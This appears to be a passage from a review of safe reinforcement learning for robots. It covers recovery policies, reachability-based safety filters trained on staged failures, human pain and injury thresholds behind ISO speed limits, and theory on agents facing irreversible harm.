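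In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) staged constraint violations instead of waiting for them. In navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull one block from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close enough to knock something over.

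These recordings train a critic and a recovery policy before the robot begins its task. When the task policy proposes an action that the critic rates as too risky, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is trained only to lower the critic's risk estimate, and the task policy only to earn reward.

This division makes it harder for the task policy to learn. Suppose it proposes a fast grab, and the recovery policy backs the arm away. If the training data contain only the retreat, the task policy can't learn that proposing the grab achieved nothing, and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the result as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task.

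Staged violations mattered more than those that happened during the task. In the block task, the robot did much worse without the initial training on staged data, but only somewhat worse when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after that training. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

Recovery RL was also tested on a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate arms, which had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. It achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. This measure doesn't reflect total harm, since 100 successes with 10 violations score about the same as 1,000 with 100.

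In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent it.

### When a spill becomes unavoidable

A recovery policy can fail because it is poorly trained or because it took over too late. If an arm yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, there is a moment when all the sweets are still in the bag but no movement of the arm can keep them there. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter designed to intervene before that moment.

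They distinguish the failure set, in which sweets have spilled, from the unsafe set, in which a spill can no longer be avoided. The unsafe set is a backward reachable tube, like the regions that Qadri and colleagues inferred from demonstrations. A person can recognise a spill in a photograph, but whether a spill is unavoidable depends on how the bag is moving, how the sweets slide and what the arm can still do.

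Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates the unsafe set from the failure set. It gives each state a value V:

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) )

The margin ℓ(s) is negative in the failure set and positive outside it, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. V is the smaller of the current margin and the best V the robot can achieve at the next step. The next V depends in the same way on the one after it, so V is the smallest margin from now on, which ShieldVLA's critic estimates. A negative V means failure is unavoidable.

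In the earlier example, a robot rolls towards a stairwell at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. Its margin is its distance from the edge, counted as negative past the edge. At 3 metres, the robot can stop with 1 metre to spare, so V = min(3, 1) = 1. At 1.5 metres, the margin is still positive, but even with full braking the robot would go 0.5 metres past the edge, so V = min(1.5, −0.5) = −0.5 and the robot is already in the unsafe set.

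V is calculated assuming the best possible action at every step, whereas SQRL's critic estimates the risk under a particular policy. A high estimate from the critic may therefore only mean that the policy takes avoidable risks.

### Learning the value from 150 deliberate spills

An engineer can write down the margin and the physics for a stairwell. For sweets in a soft bag, both are extremely hard to specify, and the cameras can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. Nakamura and colleagues learned them from recordings instead:

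1. They recorded 1,300 runs with a Franka Research 3 robot arm. In 1,000 of these the arm made random movements, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in 150 it picked up the bag and spilled sweets on the table.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings. It compresses the camera images into a long list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it.
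3. The lead author went through the runs by hand and marked the frame where any failure began. A classifier trained on these labels outputs a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures, and this output serves as the margin ℓ.
4. Reinforcement learning then estimated V inside the world model, where the arm can try actions without spilling real sweets. It also produced a safety policy that picks the action with the highest V.

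The labelling took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per run, and required only judging whether sweets had visibly spilled. Nobody had to label the states in which a spill had become unavoidable or demonstrate how to rescue a tilting bag, because calculating V provides both.

While the arm works, the filter predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small positive threshold in that state, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The threshold leaves room for errors and delays.

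To measure how much accuracy the method loses by learning from images, the researchers tested it on a simulated car and a round obstacle, for which they could calculate V exactly. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based safety policy avoided it from 240 of them, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the car's true position.

### How much the filter prevented

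In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, both red blocks fell, and the failure classifier gave a negative margin only at step 28, after they had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The researchers then ran a task policy 50 times with each of several filters. Training had penalized the policy for knocking over blocks, but it still knocked them over in more than a third of its runs.

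| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The version of SQRL in this test used the same world model and failure classifier as the latent filter. With a threshold of 0.1, SQRL failed in 14 of 50 runs and the latent filter failed in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence against SQRL is that halving its threshold prevented only three more failures and left 70% of the tasks unfinished. But Nakamura and colleagues report only one threshold for the latent filter in this task, so we can't tell from the table whether it is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

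For the physical test, the researchers needed a task policy that would reliably spill sweets, so they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. If the filter had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Three of the four spills lost a single sweet each, and the worst lost 24% of the contents.

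The filter didn't hinder a good policy. A policy trained on careful lifts spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. When a person controlled the arm, the filter slowed side-to-side swings of the bag but still allowed them, and it overrode a sharp pull upwards.

Although trained only on red bags of Skittles, the filter also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. It started to intervene before one of those spills, but too late to stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

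### Rehearsing failures before practice

The latent filter protects a policy that has finished learning. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used staged failures to protect an arm while it continued to learn. The aim was to prevent failures that a person has to put right, such as breaking an object or letting a ball roll out of reach.

For each task, a person controlled the arm remotely to record three kinds of demonstrations: completing the task, recovering from a near failure, and deliberately failing in ways the arm was likely to fail later. Each kind took 10 to 20 minutes to record, or 30 to 60 minutes per task in total.

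A world model learned from the task and failure demonstrations, and a recovery policy learned from the recovery demonstrations. Before each action, the world model predicts the next few steps and adds up the predicted violations:

C_H = Σ γ^i C(z_i, a_i), for i = 0 to H

Here C is the predicted violation at each step, z_i is the predicted latent state i steps ahead, and H is how far ahead the model predicts. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and the model predicts a certain collision three steps ahead and no other violation. The total is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the recovery policy takes over.

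The researchers tested this on a real Franka arm in three tasks. The arm had to push a supposedly fragile object past a wall without touching the wall, push an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its way, and kick a ball towards a target on uneven artificial turf without losing it over the boundary. Over 50 training episodes, the arm had on average 73.1% fewer failures than with the same learning algorithm without the added protection. The chart behind this comparison counts failing steps, not failing episodes, so one long failure may count several times.

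The protected arm's average reward also rose by 11.3% from before training to after. The unprotected arm's rose by 15.0%, though it started from lower scores. After training, the protected arm scored higher than the unprotected arm in two of the three tasks and slightly lower in the wall task. Protection therefore didn't reduce the reward much, but the results don't show that it made the arm learn faster.

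### Thousands of failures in simulation

For larger tests, Li and colleagues created FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks similar to the physical ones. Protection reduced the number of episodes with failures by 43.6% on average, but many remained. On the real arm, it had reduced the number of failing steps by 73.1%. The table gives the number of failing episodes in one million training steps, along with the results when the researchers replaced part of the system.

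| Task | Full system | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object near a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The real arm received about five commands per second. At that rate, the full system's failure counts would work out to one call for human help every one to four minutes. A million steps would take more than two days, far longer than the 50 episodes on the real arm.

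The predictive world model and the learned recovery policy helped most in the ball task, where the ball keeps moving after the robot has acted. Replacing the world model with Recovery RL's simpler critic led to 92% more failures in that task. Planning an escape inside the world model, instead of using the learned policy, led to even more, perhaps because people had demonstrated recoveries that a planner would struggle to find.

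The simulated tests also needed more failure data than a person could comfortably stage by hand. The researchers added random noise to the movements of a partly trained policy and recorded between 20,000 and 200,000 steps containing failures. The recorded failures matched the mistakes the policy was likely to make later. On a real arm, however, this method would cause most of those mistakes twice, once during recording and once during training.

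Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why protection can improve performance. They show that the gain from replacing risky actions is at least

p × δ × (1 − ε)

minus a term that grows with ε. Here p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, δ is how much better safe actions are on average, and ε is how often the recovery policy fails to act safely. With p = 0.1, δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the first part comes to 0.19. The proof assumes that safe actions earn more than risky ones, which is plausible if a failure ends the task. It would not hold for the café robot, which earns more on average by carrying mugs fast, even though it breaks more of them.

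### Whether the robot needs more accidents

Nakamura and colleagues say their filter needs little or no unsafe interaction beyond what it takes to train an accurate world model. This is true of the reinforcement learning that calculates V, which can use any number of spills simulated by the world model. But the world model can simulate spills only because it was trained on real ones. The researchers acknowledge that it must train on some unsafe data, since the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict.

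Staging failures still considerably reduces the number of spills needed. One filter trained on 150 staged spills could protect a weak policy, a strong policy and a human operator, whereas policies that learned about spilling separately would each need their own spills. The protection in *Failure-Aware RL* is less complete, because the arm still fails during training. Those failures don't improve its world model or recovery policy, which stay fixed.

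Staging a failure has an advantage over simulating it, because real physics determines what happens and nobody has to program how sweets slide out of a bag. But people still choose which failures to stage, and they may not think of the one that matters. If every deliberate spill starts with a sharp pull, the data may not show what happens when the bag catches on a drawer handle.

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. In one test with the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model only on recordings in which the car went straight or turned left. The filter then marked states as unsafe if the only escape was to turn right, because the model had no data on right turns. This error limits the car unnecessarily but does not endanger it. The more dangerous error occurs when the model predicts a safe outcome for an action missing from its training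 data.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of such an error. They trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never entered a certain dangerous area. The model then predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter.

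Their remedy is to count an action as a failure if the model has too little data to predict its result. Like Wendl and colleagues, they judge this by how much several neural networks disagree, but they subtract the uncertainty that comes from chance:

u = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose the networks predict whether a wooden block will fall left or right. If they all give each side a 50% chance, both terms are 0.69, so u is 0. The uncertainty is then attributed to chance, and more data would not help. If half the networks give left a 100% chance and the other half give right a 100% chance, the average prediction is still 50% for each side, but each network's own entropy is 0, so u is 0.69, a sign that the model lacks data.

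The filter uses a new margin:

min( ℓ, κ(ε − u) )

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even when the model predicts a perfectly safe result. The calculation of V then works as before, so the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

The share of unsafe states that the filter catches depends heavily on ε. In a test with the simulated car, the filter identified 95% of unsafe states, although its training data contained no failures. When the researchers raised ε by 0.3, this dropped to 43%. They set ε by conformal prediction, the method that Kwon and colleagues used for their safety margin, so that movements like those in the training data rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch.

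### The price of extra caution

Seo and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each filter 1,000 times, so the comparison is more reliable than the earlier one with 50 runs.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
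| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar actions only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Both, without separating chance from lack of data | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The second row is the original latent filter. The new filter, which also treats unfamiliar actions as a danger, cut failures by a third, but it intervened about five times as often, and most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. The filter in the last row treats ordinary randomness as a danger too. It prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

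The filter in the third row learned only from successful runs and treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous. In this task, it failed no more often than the filter trained on known failures, which complicates the case for staging failures. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone, so the failure examples still helped.

Like SafeOpt, however, a filter trained only on successes can't distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one that nobody has tried.

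The researchers also tested their filter on a real arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower without making it collapse. Their data contained 480 successful runs, 150 runs of random movement without contact, and 90 collapses, which can't include most of the ways a tower can fall. When the arm replayed 50 recorded sequences that had ended in collapse, the new filter prevented more collapses than the original latent filter did.

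Disagreement between networks is only an indirect sign of error. Seo and colleagues warn that a world model can be wrong even about familiar situations. They also warn that their networks are separate from the world model and may not reflect its true uncertainty. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs its movements or view.

### Changing what counts as failure

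Both latent filters calculate V for one definition of failure. If the arm must also stay away from a vase, somebody has to define the new failure set and calculate V again. AnySafe, a later latent filter, lets a person specify the constraint with an image at run time, but it still depends on a world model that can predict which actions lead to the scene in the image.

An image also works only for harm that a camera can see, such as a spill but not a bruise under a sleeve. The "fragile" object in *Failure-Aware RL* shows a similar limit. The researchers assumed it was fragile and counted any contact with the wall as damage, so the arm's data didn't include how hard a knock it would take to break the object. They could have found out by breaking a few cheap objects, but nobody could collect data on crushed fingers that way.

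## Injury data and the cost of striking a person

Researchers can't injure people to find out how hard a robot may press on them, so they have used two substitutes. Some have measured damage to dead animal tissue, and others have pressed and struck volunteers only until it began to hurt. Engineers convert both kinds of measurement into speed limits, which a robot can follow without first learning from collisions with people.

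### Weights dropped on pig tissue

Haddadin and colleagues, in *On making robots understand safety* (2012), dropped weights onto samples of pig abdomen. They varied the weights' mass, speed and tip shape, and graded the damage from each drop with the AO classification, which surgeons use to describe injuries to skin, muscles, nerves and blood vessels.

For each shape, such data give the highest acceptable speed for a given mass. Suppose one tip does no damage at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second with a 2-kilogram weight, and up to 0.7 metres per second with an 8-kilogram weight. If the limit falls in a straight line between those two results, a 5-kilogram robot with the same tip has a limit of 1.1 metres per second. A sharper tip would have lower limits.

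The relevant mass is the reflected mass, which is how heavy the robot feels at the point of contact in the direction of the blow. It changes with the arm's pose, much as a door feels light at the handle and heavy near the hinges. Haddadin and colleagues' control program calculates the reflected mass, looks up the corresponding speed limit and slows the robot if it is exceeding that limit.

This requires the robot to know a lot about a collision before it happens. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, point out that the method assumes a stationary person and a known point of contact. It also needs the exact angle of contact to calculate the reflected mass, and a real robot doesn't have that information.

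### Pressing until it hurts

Tests on pig tissue can show when a blow damages skin, but not when it would cause a person pain. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets its limits at the onset of pain. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification allows no injuries, even slight ones. Pain is a practical substitute for injury because it usually starts at a lower force, and because an ethics committee is more likely to approve a study that causes pain than one that causes injury.

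Some of the limits come from a University of Mainz study funded by DGUV, the German accident insurance organisation. DGUV summarises the study in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* and also describes the procedure in *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body, in three rounds. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against each point and increased the force steadily. The volunteers pushed a button when the pressure became painful.

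Pain thresholds varied greatly between volunteers. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 or more. (One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple.) On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. Whoever sets a force limit for a robot therefore has to decide how many people it may hurt. Contact at a fingertip limit of 58 newtons would hurt half of these volunteers, and at 35 newtons it would hurt a tenth of them.

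The study's 12,047 measurements caused only 16 small bruises, across ten people. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the tested points, but warns that they don't readily apply to sick people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than other volunteers, and 40 of the 100 were metalworkers, so the figures may be somewhat high for café staff.

The plunger pressed slowly, so it did not reproduce a blow from a moving robot. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports three further studies at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute that aimed to replace limits that were mostly still provisional. The researchers used the Mainz machine for clamping and built a pendulum for impacts. They could raise the pendulum's speed by about 0.01 metres per second at a time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened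 to nature sounds through headphones so that they couldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

The Fraunhofer team tested the arms and legs first and moved on to the rest of the body only after finding that the forces that cause pain were far below those that cause severe injuries. SafeOpt enlarged its set of safe gains with similar caution. The team never tested the neck muscle, one of the places where a robot could do the most harm, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions and make a volunteer lose consciousness.

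Behrens and Pliske also explain why a single force limit isn't enough. On a small area, the same force produces more pressure, so the permitted force is:

permitted force = the smaller of (pressure limit × contact area) and the force limit

If the pressure limit is 100 newtons per square centimetre and the force limit is 150 newtons, a tip with an area of half a square centimetre may press with at most 50 newtons. For tips of 1.5 square centimetres or more, the force limit applies.

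### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

Thumm and colleagues note that robots that stop when they detect contact react too slowly to reduce the first spike of force by much. A robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, so engineers need to convert the permitted force into a maximum speed.

ISO/TS 15066 does this by treating the body part as a spring. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) gives the energy that the spring can absorb before the force reaches its limit:

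E_max = F_max² / (2k)

Here F_max is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The model makes the pessimistic assumption that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the spring. Setting ½μv² equal to E_max gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The reduced mass μ combines the mass of the body part, m_H, with the effective mass of the robot, m_R:

μ = m_H × m_R / (m_H + m_R)

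For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a permitted force of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 4.4 kilograms. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus whatever it carries. An empty-handed arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts therefore counts as 15 kilograms. The calculation is:

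1. μ = 4.4 × 15 / 19.4 = 3.4 kilograms.
2. E_max = 65² / (2 × 75,000) = 0.028 joules.
3. v_max = 65 / √(3.4 × 75,000) = 0.13 metres per second.

A lighter arm, with 20 kilograms of moving parts, raises the limit only to about 0.14 metres per second, because the face's own 4.4 kilograms keeps μ small in both cases. Clamping the head against a wall has a much larger effect. The head can't move back, so μ becomes the robot's full 15 kilograms and the limit drops to 0.06 metres per second. For a clamped hand, which tolerates more force than a face, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates a limit of 0.13 metres per second for the heavier arm and 0.16 for the lighter one.

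These results are only as accurate as the spring model and the estimate of the robot's mass. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) finds that the constant mass generally produces lower speed limits than the reflected mass, so it usually makes robots slower than necessary. But Thumm and colleagues cite measurements showing that the constant is wrong, and a limit that is too strict in most poses may still be too loose in others. Soft covers also change the result because they lower the stiffness. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with two padded robot arms and found that a formula that included the cover's softness predicted safe speeds better overall than the original formula.

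### The limits in the 2025 standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision absorbed the contents of ISO/TS 15066, according to the safety consultancy IBF Solutions. ISO (2025) put the rules for limiting a robot's power and force in the main text of part 2, but it put the contact limits in Annex M, which is labeled "informative", meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements.

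Thumm and colleagues criticise the final draft of the revision for including a simpler rule that treats any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. They report that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed. The 30-kilogram arm in the example above would also hit a face with nearly four times the permitted energy.

The ISO standard also has a narrow scope, excluding service robots, consumer products and any place open to the public or to adults who don't work there. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that carries mugs between customers or a robot in someone's home.

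### Speed limits for a robot that learns

A designer could add the contact limits to a CMDP as a constraint cost:

c(s, a) = 1 if the robot could hit someone with more than E_max, and 0 otherwise

The race car received a similar cost, based on its kinetic energy, when it came near a tyre, but its designers chose the scale themselves. Here the threshold comes from measurements on people, whereas the costs in Safety Gym were written by hand. But the robot would still have to exceed the limit to learn to stay within it, as with other constraint costs.

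Thumm and Althoff avoid this by using a safety filter. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), they let an agent learn freely while the filter checks its movements many times during each action:

1. Turn the agent's action into an intended movement.
2. Add a braking manoeuvre that follows the same path and ends with the robot at rest.
3. Calculate all the space that the robot could occupy during both, and all the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
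4. If the two spaces don't overlap, carry out the next step of the intended movement. If they do, carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The person may move in any way at up to 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs a quarter of a second to stop, a hand 40 centimetres away could reach it in that time, so the filter has to treat contact as possible. A robot that starts at rest always has a checked braking manoeuvre available, just as SOOPER always keeps enough of its budget to switch to its prior policy.

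This filter prevents the robot from touching people while it is moving, so the robot can't hand someone a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning near people, adds a mode that slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. Contact at this speed is painless, but the robot takes 20 seconds to cover the last 10 centimetres to a person's hand.

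The 2024 version by Thumm and colleagues, called SARA shield, replaces this one low speed with energy limits based on injury and pain data. When contact is possible, it works out which part of the robot could touch which part of the body, and whether the person could be trapped or could move away. It then slows the robot until its kinetic energy is below the limit for that combination. Whether the person could be trapped matters because one study they cite found that serious skin injuries need impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the person can move away. In the face example, even the ordinary ISO limit of 0.13 metres per second is about 26 times as fast as 5 millimetres per second.

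In their experiments, the robot's energy on contact stayed below the injury thresholds, and it performed significantly better than with earlier safety methods. The guarantee holds only if the robot knows where the person is to within a fixed error and delay, and the researchers used a motion-tracking system for this. The method also limits only the force in the first half-second of contact, so a robot that has trapped someone needs another program to release them. The proof assumes the energy thresholds are correct, so if one is too high, the robot can hurt someone without violating anything the filter checks.

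Like the blocked agents in the Atari games, an agent that trains behind such a filter doesn't learn what the harm is like. That knowledge stays in the filter's table of thresholds. Because the table describes people in terms of mass, speed and shape, engineers can use it even for a robot built after the volunteers were tested.

### Sharp edges, children and hot coffee

A pain limit is a cautious substitute for an injury limit only when the contact is blunt. Thumm and colleagues cite a laboratory study of tissue samples in which sharp or edged objects damaged clamped skin at forces within the ISO limits. A person may feel little before a thin edge cuts them, so a limit based on pain can be too high to prevent the cut. Haddadin and colleagues' drop tests are better suited to studying this danger because they varied the shape of the striking object and looked for damage directly. But dead tissue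 doesn't swell or bruise over the following day, and a pig's abdomen is a poor guide to how a human eye or knuckle would be injured.

Children are a larger gap, since the Mainz study included nobody under 18. Engineers can't fill it by putting a child's measurements into the formula. Reducing the mass of the head from 4.4 to 3 kilograms and changing nothing else would raise the permitted speed from 0.13 to 0.15 metres per second, because a lighter head moves away more easily. Engineers would also need to know how much force a child's face can tolerate, which these studies of adults don't show. A child's face may also be at the height of an adult's hip, where a robot designed around adults would have a higher speed limit.

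Some critics reject permitted contact altogether. KANBrief (2015), the magazine of a German commission on workplace safety and standards, called it "untenable" to regard involuntary contact with a robot as tolerable. It raised the question of how to measure the strain of being bumped repeatedly, or of working all day in fear of a collision. The volunteers' thresholds don't measure this strain, because the volunteers had agreed to the test, could stop it at any moment, and knew that each press would be only slightly harder than the last.

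The data also cover only contact between a person and the robot or something attached to it. The contact model treats a cup of coffee as a few hundred extra grams on the end of the arm. A robot moving at 0.1 metres per second could stay within the force limits and still pour the coffee over someone's hand, or push a heavy box off a shelf onto their foot. ISO's standard doesn't cover the hazards of loads such as acids and molten metal, so the people who install the robot have to identify those themselves.

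## How much harm each case needed, and what theory says about the minimum

The Carnegie Mellon drone crashed 11,500 times to learn what to avoid, while a study of how hard a robot may press on people caused 16 small bruises. The table compares these two cases with the other six.

| Case | Who defined harm | Evidence about its causes | Harm during learning | Main assumption | Reach of the knowledge |
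|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing drone | Researchers, who counted every impact | Camera images from just before each impact | 11,500 crashes | Crashes are cheap | Buildings absent from training |
| Safety Gym | Researchers, in a written rule | Violations in simulation | Nothing physical, but up to 250,000 unsafe steps within budget for the simplest robot | The robot can always start again | New layouts in the same simulator |
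| Quadrotor tuning | Researchers, through a minimum score | Extrapolation from safe flights | None in 30 flights, then one serious crash in a later experiment | Safe starting settings and a score that changes smoothly | Faster flights by the same drone |
| Race car | Researchers, through a cost for energy near tyres | A simulator, then real driving | Average cost within budget over five training runs | The first policy is already safe on the real car | The same car and track |
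| Blocked Atari agents | Human overseers | The overseers' blocks | No catastrophes in two games, one death per 10,000 frames in a third | Overseers recognise danger in time | Other agents playing Pong |
| Walkers and an obstacle | The walkers, by where they didn't go | Shortcuts that people passed up | None | People take short routes and never break the rule | One obstacle on one floor |
| Staged spills | The lead researcher, who labelled the recordings | Safe lifts, random movements and spills | 150 spills of sweets | Later spills resemble the staged ones | Other bags of the same brand, but few of another |
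| Injury measurements | Surgeons' injury scale and volunteers' reports of pain | Presses, blows and dropped weights | Damaged pig tissue, pain, and 16 bruises in one study | Simple physics describes the contact | Any robot of known mass, speed and shape, but not contact with children |

Crashes, simulated steps and spilled sweets can't be added together, but the table shows where the harm occurred. In Safety Gym, all of it occurred in simulation, and the race car's designers moved much of theirs there. Using a cheap hull, a bag of sweets and pig tissue kept the cost of real damage low.

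The quadrotor's 30 flights, the walkers and two of the Atari games involved no recorded harm. In each case, people already knew something about the danger. Some of this knowledge came from earlier accidents that don't appear in the table. The walkers, for example, had presumably learned about obstacles by bumping into them as children. A robot that obeys injury limits also relies on earlier harm, but in that case somebody measured the harm.

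The methods that caused less harm generally relied on more assumptions. The drone's method needs little beyond a building where the drone can crash and take off again, whereas the race car's guarantee fails if its first policy is unsafe. Theorists have found that, in the worst case, a robot that assumes nothing can't avoid disaster.

### A button that nobody has pressed

Suppose the café robot finds an unlabelled button. In one possible world, the button opens a quicker route to the counter, and in another it starts a fire that destroys the robot. Before pressing it, the robot observes the same things in both worlds, so whatever rule it follows, it presses with the same probability q in both. If the button starts a fire, the fire destroys the robot with probability q. If the button opens the quicker route, the robot misses it with probability 1 − q.

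These two probabilities always add up to 1. A robot that never presses the button is safe but can't find the route, and one that always presses it finds the route only in the world without the fire. A larger neural network wouldn't help, because the data doesn't show which world the robot is in.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. They classify earlier research by how it avoids the problem. Most researchers assume that the agent can recover from any error. Some give it enough knowledge at the start to avoid fatal errors, and a few let it ask for help.

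The eight cases fit this classification fairly well. The crashing drone, Safety Gym and the staged spills rely on recovery, since the drone flies back, the simulator resets and somebody refills the bag. The quadrotor, the race car and robots with injury limits start with knowledge. The Atari agents and the robot that learns from walkers get help from people.

In reinforcement learning theory, the recovery assumption is usually ergodicity, which means the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that this fails in many applications because an agent can't recover by itself from a catastrophic action. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how a CMDP can represent such an action with a failure state that the agent never leaves. But adding this state doesn't identify which of the robot's actions lead to it.

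### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop the assumption of ergodicity and study asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that any policy could achieve from its current position. It must do this in every environment that a computer program could describe, without ever restarting.

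The goal is modest because past errors don't count. An agent at the bottom of a pit with no way out is acting optimally, since no other policy would do better from there. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent has to try everything over and over:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
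3. In that world, the agent stays short of the best available reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try again, however large n is.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns close to the maximum reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). An agent that had found such a course could stop looking for a better one.

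If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Given unlimited time, the chance of survival falls to zero. According to the theorem, the agent will either destroy itself or become "incapacitated", meaning that it never again gets a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. For agents that only have to be optimal on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, in which such opportunities may still occur but not regularly.

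"Incapacitated" is a fair word for an agent that has lost most of its abilities. The theorem also allows for a café robot with a reliable safety filter, and the word fits that robot less well because it can still carry mugs, even though it too may be unable to destroy itself.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot that can rule out some worlds in advance. If its designers have ruled out that the next fall down the stairs will bring endless reward, the robot has no reason to test this. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could never settle the question.

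A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by how probable it considers them, can stop exploring in the same way. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 25% chance to the second action giving 1 from the start and a 50% chance to it never doing so.

With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start gives an expected average reward of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so it is worth the risk. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give one falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent goes back to the safe action. If the rewards were due to begin at step 5,000, the agent would never discover them.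 It can stop exploring because it doesn't have to be optimal in every possible world.

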